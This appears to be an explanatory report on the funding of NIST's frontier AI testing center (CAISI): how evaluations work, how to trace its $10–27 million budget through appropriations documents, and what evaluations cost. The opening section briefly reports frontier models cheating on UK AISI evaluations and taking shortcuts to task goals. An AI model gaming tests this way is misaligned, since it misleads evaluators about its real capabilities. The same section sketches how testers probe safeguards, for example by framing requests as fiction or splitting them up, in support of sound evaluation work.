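# Are government agencies such as NIST funded well enough to measure frontier AI?

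## What is being measured, and which agencies do it

Measuring a frontier AI model means testing one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day to find out what it can do, how it behaves, and how well its protections against misuse work. Developers run such tests on their own models before release. Since 2023 governments have also set up public bodies to run them, so that officials do not have to take a company's word for what its product can do. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and in the European Union the task belongs to the European Commission's AI Office. In the United States it falls mainly to a center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center, best known as CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*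 (2026). Whether that is enough depends on what the center has to do and how much of the work other agencies do.

### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test, and tests of cyber capability are probably the easiest to picture. Evaluators typically put the model in a sealed-off computer network that contains a program with a known flaw. They give it the tools a human attacker would have and record whether it finds the flaw and writes working code to exploit it. They repeat the run many times, since a model may fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They also have to read the logs, because a model can reach the goal by a shortcut, such as looking up the solution online, which is not evidence of hacking skill. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in its own evaluations of frontier models. Cyber tests often compare models. For example, UK AISI and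 CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

A safeguard test measures how much time and skill it takes to get past the protections around a model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add filters that screen what users type and what the model writes back. Testers might try to get help with a nerve agent by presenting the request as fiction or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given UK AISI and CAISI access to their systems for this work. According to UK AISI, the access included non-public tools and details of how the safeguards operate, and was intended to find weaknesses and help the companies fix them.

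Both kinds of result mean little without a human comparison. If a model completes half of a set of tasks, it matters whether a professional would complete 90% of them or 10%. The human baseline is the measured performance of skilled people on the same tasks. An uplift trial instead compares how well people do with and without a model's help. For example, two groups of analysts might write the same report, with only one group allowed to use the model. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, a page describing the center's teams, lists uplift studies of productivity among the Applied Systems team's activities.

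Different tests need different versions of a model. For a capability test, evaluators generally want the safeguards off, because if the model refuses to write an exploit, they can't tell whether it could have written one. For a safeguard test, they want the safeguards that the public version will have, and preferably some inside knowledge of how those safeguards work. Only the developer of a closed model can supply the version without safeguards or the inside knowledge, so a public evaluator needs the developer's cooperation as well as money.

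An evaluation also differs from a technical standard, although NIST works on both. An evaluation is a finding about a particular model at a particular date, while a standard is an agreed method that many organizations can apply to many products over several years. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation) is closer to a standard, though it is guidance and not yet a formal standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build assessments suited to their own purposes. The draft does not report what any particular model can do. A good method may stay useful through several generations of models, whereas an evaluation loses much of its value when the developer releases the next version.

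### NIST and its two AI efforts

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, calls itself "the nation's lead agency for measurement science and standards" (NIST, 2026). Its AI standards and guidelines are voluntary. Its two main AI efforts are CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, which NIST slides from March 2026 show side by side (NIST, 2026). The two are easy to confuse, particularly when someone quotes a figure for "AI at NIST".

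CAISI, the research unit that does the frontier testing described above, reports directly to the NIST director. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco, and its small teams cover subjects such as cyber attack, chemistry and biology, the security of AI agents (systems that act on a computer by themselves), and the general capabilities of American and foreign models.

The Information Technology Laboratory is a much older part of the agency. NIST credits it with over 40 years of AI-related research, and its AI program covers measurement science, guidance on testing, and standards. In July 2026 it also launched a platform, described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, where developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that NIST keeps sealed. Sealing the data addresses a well-known weakness of public benchmarks, which is that a model may have seen the questions during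 training and score well from memory. According to NIST's announcement (2026), participants learn how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics. The first three tasks are in image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety. A second program at the laboratory, NIST GenAI, tests systems that generate text, images or other media against systems that try to detect such material.

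This is real AI measurement, and CAISI presumably benefits from having the laboratory's experts in the same agency. But testing how well a model reads genomic images is very different from testing whether it can attack a power company, and funding for the first does not also cover the second. Estimates of the funds available for frontier measurement should therefore separate the laboratory's programs from CAISI's.

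Changes to the center's name also cause confusion. It began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his department said it would stay within NIST. MeriTalk reported that administration officials explained dropping "safety" as a shift toward innovation and standards, but also quoted Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as saying that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions".

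The center's latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, signed by President Trump on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that existing statutes keep the old term. The official new name is the title of NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the center's careers page, which NIST updated on 30 September, already uses it. Much of the task list on the CAISSI page repeats the Commerce Department's text of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the renaming does not seem to have changed the center's job. "CAISI" remains the more useful name for tracing funding, since it was in use for most of the relevant period.

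The center is still formally a unit of NIST, but it is less clear who directs it. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two unnamed former officials said in an ABC News story that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

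### How the center gets its models

CAISI cannot require anyone to hand over a model. It tests what developers provide under voluntary agreements, and they decide what use to make of its findings. ABC News contrasts this with the federal road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards.

The center announced its most recent agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center may test models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do joint research with the companies. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or absent safeguards, for the reason given above. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*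 presents the arrangement as a way to make safeguards stronger and evaluations more reliable, which suggests that the companies expect to benefit from it.

By the date of that announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. This is the figure usually cited for the center's output, and it is a decent record for so small a body. But it is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by depth, and an evaluation could be anything from a few days of automated tests to a long investigation with outside experts. Depending on the mix, 40 evaluations could be anything from a modest to an astonishing achievement for $10 million a year.

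The center can test a model without the developer's agreement if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because anyone with enough computing power can then download and run it. This allows an American agency to test Chinese models whose makers have signed nothing. NIST lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, from April 2026, and the center has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Testing open models is limited mostly by staff and computing power, but testing closed ones would still require the developer's consent even if the center had a larger budget.

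### The other agencies in the work

CAISI does some of its testing with other agencies. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. The founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The members contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources, and take part in joint risk assessments. For example, a nuclear weapons specialist from a national laboratory may help judge a model's answers while remaining on the Energy Department's payroll. This help is valuable, but it does not appear in CAISI's budget, and the other agencies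 can presumably withdraw it when their own work is urgent.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three other bodies in charge of measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and to work out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination. The three were also to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. NIST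 is one of several offices to be consulted, through the Secretary of Commerce.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches, and CISA to help bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. The order created no licensing requirement and provided no money. The agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

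CAISI's $10 million is therefore only part of what the federal government spends on measuring frontier AI, and nobody outside government can work out the total because the NSA's budget is secret. The other agencies' work does not replace CAISI's. The benchmarking process in the June order covers cyber capabilities but not chemical and biological risks, and CAISI's tasks still include leading unclassified evaluations of all three. Later that month Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking that the center be allowed to continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish it where possible. A classified benchmark is of limited use to a hospital or an outside researcher, so some public testing seems worth paying for even if the NSA does its part well.

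### What "enough" would have to mean

The federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is numbered by the year it ends, so FY2027 began on 1 October 2026. An authorization is a law that creates a program or caps its funding but does not provide the money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated amount. Obernolte has announced a bill to write CAISI into law, which could stop each new administration from abolishing or reinventing it, but the center would still need an appropriation to pay its staff.

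Policymakers also disagree about what Congress would be paying for. At the hearing where Obernolte announced his plan, he called the center's model evaluations essential to equipping the regulators of particular industries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported putting the center into law but said that standards were "the focus that they should have". A center that mainly wrote standards could probably do respectable work with a small permanent staff. One that had to test each important model before release would need people and computing available whenever a developer had a model ready, and if the tests took six weeks, it would miss a 30-day deadline. Whether the funding is adequate therefore depends on which duties the center is given, and how thoroughly and quickly it must carry them out.

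## How to trace the money through the budget documents

The budget documents for a federal program span about three years, from the agency's first draft request to the record of what it spent. CAISI has at least five different budget figures, ranging from $10 million to $28 million. Most come directly from official documents, so reconciling them mainly means working out what each document was for.

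The years are also easy to mix up, because NIST works on several budgets at once. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides by two NIST officials, listed a FY2026 spending plan under review, a FY2027 request before Congress and a FY2028 request in preparation. A figure for "CAISI's budget" without a year and a stage could belong to any of the three.

### From the President's request to the record of spending

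NIST settles its budget request with the Commerce Department and then with the White House's Office of Management and Budget, before the President sends the whole federal request to Congress. The request is good evidence of what an administration wants, but it doesn't reliably predict what an agency will get. For FY2026, the administration asked for $831.9 million for NIST, and Congress provided $1,847.1 million. Much of the difference was money for local projects, but Congress also provided $843.9 million for NIST's own laboratory research, more than the $707.2 million the administration had requested.

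Each agency then explains its part of the request in a congressional justification, which goes through the budget line by line and is where CAISI appears by name. Two pages of NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* are especially useful. NIST-8 is a control table with the dollars and staff for every line, and NIST-16 explains the proposed increase for AI. A justification is an argument for more money, so its claims about need call for some caution. Its tables of past years are more straightforward and show the last completed year, the current year and the request side by side.

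The House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write their own bill for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies (CJS), which includes NIST's money. The bill sets a total for each account, and an accompanying report explains how the committee wants the agency to divide it. These reports also contain useful tables, such as the disclosure of local projects and the comparative statement of budget authority in the Senate committee's *Senate Report 119-44*. The committees' numbers are proposals, and the final number may match neither.

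When the two chambers agree, they pass a single act and publish a joint explanatory statement that divides the account totals among programs. For FY2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the committees released the agreed text on 5 January 2026, the House passed it on 8 January, and the Senate passed it on 15 January, three and a half months into the fiscal year. CAISI's amount for the year is in the explanatory statement. Agencies have to follow the statement's directions, and they need the committees' approval before they cut a program listed there or move its money elsewhere.

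Each agency must send the committees a spend plan within 45 days of enactment, setting out how it will use the money. NIST's plan would probably be the best source for what the center actually received in FY2026. But Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), from March, and the June slides both show the plan as still under review within the executive branch. Anyone checking the center's allocation mid-year therefore had to rely on the explanatory statement and the justification.

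The last step is obligations, which are legal commitments to pay, such as signed contracts and salaries. They are the closest measure of money actually used, but they appear late. NIST reported its FY2025 obligations in the FY2027 justification, so the final figures for FY2026 should appear in the one for FY2028. Obligations can differ substantially from appropriations. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in FY2025 and obligated $38.2 million of it, or about 75%, compared with at least 97% for its quantum and biotechnology lines. NIST did not lose the remaining $12.8 million, because its research funds stay available until spent. However, the table reports AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of that money was meant for CAISI.

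### Why the law has no line for CAISI

Congress funds NIST through three accounts. Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) pays for the laboratories and CAISI. Industrial Technology Services supports manufacturers, and Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs.

Congress appropriates STRS as a lump sum. The legal text that NIST proposed for FY2027 is typical. It provides $729,159,000 "to remain available until expended", sets one internal limit, on transfers to a NIST fund for shared costs, and does not mention AI. NIST divides the money among programs in its own budget tables. One program covers critical and emerging technologies, with separate lines for AI, quantum science and biotechnology. CAISI is part of the AI line, and its $10 million is less than 1% of the FY2026 account.

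Because Congress doesn't write every center's amount into law, NIST can move a few researchers to a more urgent project without needing a new law. But an outsider can't confirm the center's funding from the act, and the center's protection depends on the explanatory statement, whose wording was fairly weak for FY2026.

### "Up to" $10 million, "no less than" $55 million

The FY2026 statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI. The $55 million is a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could comply while spending $60 million on AI and, on a literal reading, only $6 million on CAISI.

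The phrase "up to" sets only a maximum, so Congress did not guarantee the center $10 million, although people often quote the figure as if it had. The members who negotiated the statement presumably expected the center to get close to the full amount. Replacing "up to" with "no less than" would make the center's funding more secure at no cost.

The floor for AI is consistent with NIST's control table, which lists $56.0 million for AI in FY2026. The same row shows 93 positions and 82 full-time equivalents (FTE). A position is an approved job, while an FTE is one person-year worked, so a job filled in April, halfway through the fiscal year, counts as about half an FTE. Both numbers cover all of NIST's AI work, including the Information Technology Laboratory's, so the 82 FTE are not the size of CAISI's staff and include many people who have never tested a frontier model.

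Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article published by a grant-writing company, opens by stating that CAISI had received "its largest funding allocation in history: $55 million" and calls this an operating budget. A few paragraphs later, the article divides the sum into $10 million for the center's operations and $45 million for NIST's wider AI research, which is about right, and adds that the $10 million only matches the two previous years. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think the center's budget was more than five times its actual size.

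A letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than twenty other organizations is more careful. It gives $55 million for NIST's AI work, "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI, but it also omits the "up to" before the $10 million.

CAISI would look reasonably well funded for a testing body of its kind if it received the full $55 million a year, but most of that money pays for NIST's other AI work.

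### Reconciling the center's own figures

Even after separating the center from the rest of NIST's AI work, there are several figures to explain.

The first discrepancy is small. The explanatory statement sets a maximum of $10 million for the center in FY2026, but NIST puts the center's existing base at $11 million on page NIST-16 of the justification, without explaining the difference. NIST's AI line, at $56.0 million, is also $1 million above the $55 million in the statement, so NIST may have assigned the extra million to CAISI. This is a guess, and rounding or a different treatment of overheads could also account for the difference. Either base will do for most purposes, as long as comparisons use the same one throughout. Growth to $27 million is a 145% increase from $11 million and a 170% increase from $10 million.

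For FY2027 the administration asked for a large increase, and here the official documents disagree about the result. According to the justification, CAISI would have $27 million. According to the June slides from Gates and Szakal, it would go from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The House Science Committee's staff supplied the missing piece in the charter (the background paper) for a hearing on 22 July, House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NIST's whole AI line would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million, and that rise has two components:

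- $16.053 million to expand CAISI;
- $0.947 million in adjustments to the base of the AI line.

The $27 million figure is CAISI's $11 million base plus the $16.053 million expansion, which comes to $27.053 million. The $28 million figure in the slides is the same base plus the entire $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI line, so it includes an adjustment that belongs to all of NIST's AI work.

That adjustment is an allowance for rising costs such as pay and health insurance. It comes to about 1.7% of the AI line, and NIST added the same percentage to its quantum and biotechnology lines. If CAISI received only its own share, the adjustment would add roughly $186,000 to its base of $11 million, and the center's total would be about $27.2 million. So $27 million is the better figure. The extra million is small by federal standards, but it would be about 9% of the center's existing base.

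A different confusion arises because "$11 million" appears twice on page NIST-16 with two meanings. NIST divides the proposed increase into $11 million for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. Separately, it states that the increase "is in addition to the existing base of $11 million". The House charter runs the two together, with a sentence in which the requested increase "includes a base of $11 million" to expand evaluations. Taken at face value, this could mean that the center has no existing budget, or that only $5 million of the request is new. NIST's page settles the matter:

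| Component of the FY2027 request for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Existing base | $11 million |
| Increase for rapid testing | $11 million |
| Increase for research and published evaluations | $5 million |
| Total | $27 million |

The hardest figure to trace is about $15 million, which people reach by adding a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund to the center's annual funding. Congress created the fund in 2017 to pay for technology projects at civilian agencies, and the General Services Administration (GSA) oversees it, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. NIST's justification records a transfer of $4.3 million from the GSA to the STRS account in FY2025, "for IT modernization". Adding that to a base of $10 million or $11 million gives $14.3 million or $15.3 million, so the transfer may well be the source of the figure. But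 the justification doesn't mention the fund or CAISI in connection with the transfer, so the link isn't established.

Even if the whole $4.3 million went to the center, it would not belong in an estimate of annual funding, because it appears only in the FY2025 column and not in those for FY2026 or FY2027. From February 2024, the GSA also required agencies to repay the fund at least half of a new investment, and in May 2025 it began to favor full repayment. Such a loan can buy computing equipment a year or two early, which may be very useful to an evaluator, but it can't support permanent staff, and the repayments would come out of later budgets.

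### How earmarks distort NIST's total

NIST's overall budget rose about 60%, from $1,157.0 million in FY2025 to $1,847.1 million in FY2026. In a statement, ARI welcomed a "major increase" for the agency. From these totals alone, a reader might reasonably assume that NIST had plenty of new money and could give some to CAISI.

Most of the increase in NIST's budget from FY2025 to FY2026 was earmarks. An earmark, officially "congressionally directed spending" or "community project funding", is money that members of Congress direct to a particular project, usually in their own state or district. NIST passes this money on and can't use it for its own research. The FY2026 total includes $663.2 million of earmarks, with $405.3 million in the STRS account and $257.9 million in the construction account. FY2025 had none because Congress funded that year with a stopgap law that left them out, which makes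 the increase look larger.

Without earmarks, NIST's budget rose from $1,157.0 million to $1,183.9 million. Funding for building repairs grew by slightly more than that increase, while funding for the laboratories, the part of STRS that includes CAISI, fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. NIST's AI line still grew from $51.0 million to $56.0 million, so other laboratory programs must have lost about $18 million.

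Some earmarks have "artificial intelligence" in their names, so someone searching the STRS account by keyword could easily count them as part of NIST's own AI budget. For example, *University of Maryland*, an entry in the earmark catalog of the campaign group Citizens Against Government Waste, lists $1.031 million in that account for the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence in FY2026. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) makes the opposite error by calling the $55 million an earmark, although the money pays for NIST's continuing work and has no outside recipient.

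The simplest remedy is to use a source that separates earmarks from the rest of NIST's funding. Both sets of NIST slides do this, as does the American Institute of Physics' budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), which excludes earmarks unless it notes otherwise.

### The new categories in the FY2027 request

Comparing budgets over time is also difficult because NIST changed its categories. Earlier requests divided the STRS account into Laboratory Programs, Corporate Services, and Standards Coordination and Special Programs. The FY2027 request replaces these with seven programs organized by subject, such as cybersecurity and communications, advanced manufacturing, and the critical and emerging technologies program that contains AI. The new categories are more useful to readers interested in AI, since the old headings indicated very little about what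 the money was for. But hardly any headings in the FY2027 justification match those in older ones.

Agencies deal with this by publishing a crosswalk, a table that converts one set of categories into the other. NIST's is on pages NIST-78 and NIST-79. The first page puts the FY2027 request into the old categories: $649.0 million for Laboratory Programs, $15.2 million for Corporate Services and $66.5 million for Standards Coordination and Special Programs. The second page puts FY2025 and FY2026 into the new categories. A reader can therefore follow either set of categories from FY2025 to FY2027.

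The crosswalk only partly fixes this problem, because it has no row for AI or CAISI, and its smallest relevant unit is the whole emerging technologies program. The useful comparison for AI is on page NIST-13, where NIST gives the AI line for FY2025, FY2026 and FY2027 on the same basis. The justification has no comparable AI figure for any year before FY2025.

The crosswalk also has some small inconsistencies. It gives two totals for FY2027, $730.695 million and $730.659 million, apparently because two digits were swapped. More importantly, it lists the emerging technologies program at $171.3 million in FY2027, while the control table lists $173.0 million. These discrepancies don't affect the figures for CAISI, but they are a reason to take amounts from the control table and use the crosswalk only to see how the categories correspond.

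### The amounts from FY2023 to FY2027

The series below combines these figures, in millions of dollars. "Laboratory funding" is the STRS account without earmarks, and a dash means that NIST's slides and justification from 2026 give no figure.

| Year and stage | NIST total | Earmarks | Laboratory funding | NIST's AI line | CAISI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| FY2023, enacted | – | – | – | – | – |
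| FY2024, enacted | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 857.2 | – | – |
| FY2025, enacted | 1,157.0 | 0 | 857.2 | 51.0 | – |
| FY2026, requested | 831.9 | 0 | 707.2 | – | – |
| FY2026, enacted | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 843.9 | 56.0 | "up to" 10 (explanatory statement); 11 (NIST's base) |
| FY2027, requested | 853.9 | 0 | 729.2 | 73.0 | 27 |
| FY2027, House committee | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 725.4 | – | – |

The early years have gaps because the slides begin with FY2024 and the justification with FY2025. Cummings puts the center's funding at $10 million in both FY2024 and FY2025. That is plausible, but the justification can't confirm it because it does not separate the center from the rest of the AI line in FY2025.

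AI has become a higher priority within NIST. Its share of laboratory funding rose from about 6% in FY2025 to just under 7% in FY2026, and would reach 10% under the FY2027 request. CAISI's expansion is the only program increase in that request. The administration proposed cutting quantum science by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million and basic measurement research by $52.9 million, relative to an inflation-adjusted base. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work would only keep up with costs, at about $46 million.

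CAISI would do extremely well relative to its own past. But the $16 million would go to an agency whose laboratories were losing over $100 million, and CAISI relies on that agency for buildings, administration and expert colleagues, so its effective resources would probably rise by somewhat less than the request suggests.

### Where FY2027 stands

Congress has not passed a full-year budget for FY2027, so the $27 million remains a proposal.

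The House Appropriations Committee published its version, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), at the end of April. It would give the STRS account $1,000.0 million, well above the $729.2 million the administration requested. But $274.6 million of this is earmarks, which leaves $725.4 million for the laboratories, slightly less than the request. The committee's Democrats describe it as a cut of $119 million. NIST's June slides report the House figures for each account without a separate amount for AI or CAISI, so we can't tell from them whether the committee accepted the increase for the center. The House had passed three of its twelve spending bills by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), and the CJS bill was not among them.

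The Senate Appropriations Committee did not release its bill text, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), until 12 November, and labeled it a draft for markup. The introduction to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses support for AI research at NIST and two other science agencies, but attaches no amount. A general sentence like this is no evidence that the center would get its $27 million. A dollar figure next to the center's name in the NIST section of a committee report or explanatory statement would be evidence, and its strength would depend on whether the words before the figure are "up to" or "no less than".

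In the meantime, NIST is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually at the previous year's rate. The House approved it on 1 September (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, 2026), and it became law the next day. It lasts until 11 December and, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), largely maintains FY2026 levels. For those first 72 days of the fiscal year, the center would receive about $2 million at an annual rate of $10 million, or over $5 million at the requested rate of $27 million. NIST can also keep using any money left from earlier years.

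Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* notes that a stopgap also generally prevents agencies from starting new activities unless Congress writes in an exception, known as an anomaly, and that agencies may slow hiring and awards. CAISI can keep working, but NIST would struggle to justify recruiting for 34 additional positions that Congress might never fund.

As of 30 November, another stopgap seemed the most likely outcome. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, as expecting one that runs "until sometime in February or March". The White House had reportedly suggested 31 March, halfway through the fiscal year. It had also sent Congress a list of spending requests to attach. Trapnell mentions requests for defense, a missile shield and fighting wildfires, but none for CAISI, although the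 list includes other priorities that the article does not name.

A further delay would also leave the decision to new leaders, because Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Patty Murray, who is due to lead the Senate committee, wants the final negotiations to happen then. The center could gain or lose from this, since the new leaders might be more generous to NIST as a whole but would not be bound by their predecessors' bills. If Congress instead extended the stopgap for the whole year without an exception for CAISI, the center would lose the increase and stay at roughly $10 million or $11 million until October 2027.

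### Errors to check for

- Quoting NIST's AI total as the center's budget. A figure between $51 million and $73 million almost certainly covers all of NIST's AI work.
- Leaving out "up to". The FY2026 explanatory statement gives the center a maximum.
- Treating a request or a committee bill as money in hand. Until a full-year act passes, $27 million is what the administration asked for.
- Measuring NIST's growth with earmarks included, or comparing a total that has them with one that does not.
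- Reading the FY2026 obligations in the justification as actual spending. NIST published its figure of $70.0 million for AI in April 2026, when the year was only half over. It is an estimate that combines the $56.0 million appropriation with about $14 million left from earlier years.
- Using the cost breakdown on page NIST-19 to work out what NIST spends on AI staff, equipment or contracts. The heading refers to AI, but the yearly totals also include quantum science and biotechnology. Only the final column, which shows the proposed increase, is specific to AI.
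- Adding one-time or repayable money to the annual budget, and then comparing the sum with another agency's annual budget.

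## What one evaluation costs

An evaluation has two costs, and people often quote one when they mean the other. Building a test can take a team a year or more. Running the finished test on a new model may take a few days and a few thousand dollars of computing. An evaluator pays to build a test once, and again when models outgrow it, but pays to run it on every model. The cost per model is therefore roughly:

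cost of running the test on that model + (cost of building the test ÷ number of models tested before it wears out)

The clearest published figures for the cost of building an evaluation are in biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, estimates that LAB-Bench, a large set of biology research questions, cost $2.9 million to build, and that the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus research, cost $0.4 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the virology test's development, reports in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that the test has 322 questions. At METR's estimate, that is about $1,240 per question. SecureBio, which built the virology test, gives a lower range for biology benchmarks in general in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It puts them at tens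 to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and a fraction of that to run on each new model.

The number of models tested matters about as much as the price. Building a $2.9 million test would add about $112,000 to the cost of each evaluation if the evaluator used it on 26 models before replacing it, and about $483,000 if the evaluator used it on only six.

### Staff

Staff usually cost more than computing in an evaluation. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) priced a technical employee at CAISI at about $350,000 a year, or $6,700 a week. It started from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by about 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other overheads. The multiplier comes from NIST's ratio of operating costs to salaries, so it seems reasonable for a center inside NIST. IFP acknowledges that a flat rate overstates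 the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, some of whom would need more than the ordinary scale allows.

Much of the work is hard to automate. A model's score depends on the software and tools around it, so staff have to try several setups to find out what the model can do. Checking the logs for shortcuts and faulty questions is also slow. IFP describes evaluators searching hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning.

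IFP uses percentages to estimate everything else. It adds 10% to the personnel bill for further overheads, then budgets 10% of that total for contractors and grants, and 8% for computing. The computing share comes to about $31,000 a year for each technical employee. This may be enough for someone who mostly builds tests, but someone who runs long tests on expensive models could spend it in a few weeks.

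### Computing

Developers charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Evaluators therefore limit how many tokens a model can use in each attempt. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Irregular, a company that ran similar tests alongside the institute, paid less than $1 for an easy task, up to $20 for most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few.

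Each attempt at a task costs little, but an evaluation requires many attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's set of 71 cyber tasks, each of which a model attempts five times. At $10 an attempt, testing one model costs $3,550.

UK AISI also has a much longer cyber test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps. According to the institute's paper, cited in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026), the best run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80. It used 100 million tokens, took around ten hours and completed 22 steps.

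A far higher figure, $12,500 per attempt, also circulated. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces it to multiplying the 100-million-token limit by the output price of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. But output tokens are the most expensive kind, and a model working through a long task spends most of its tokens rereading its earlier work, which is much cheaper. Crosley reports that when UK AISI priced such runs in July, they cost roughly $85 each with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM, an open-weight model. Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, so a run with the same mix of tokens would cost about $425. The $12,500 estimate was therefore probably about 30 times too high.

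Evaluators can make any of these tests cheaper by lowering the token limit, but then they may underestimate what the model can do. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Each doubling of the limit adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

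Irregular calculates the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the limit on each attempt rises, this cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then climbs as more money goes to attempts that still fail. Setting the limit near the lowest point avoids a lot of waste. But a government also wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do, and that attacker might spend well past that point.

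In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model got one attempt at each problem, which ended after $300 of spending or 72 hours. The spending limit therefore capped the cost of a full run at $20,400 per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

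Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups. The model solved five problems across all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in computing. Each solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, ranging from $363 to $1,384, so the standard run would have missed them all. An evaluator that spent about $20,000 would have reported that the model could solve 3% of the problems, and spending eleven times as much would have raised that figure to 7%. Part of the difference is luck, since the model solved one of the problems in only two of four attempts.

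### Falling prices and rising bills

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even though the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. These figures come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which combined token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering.

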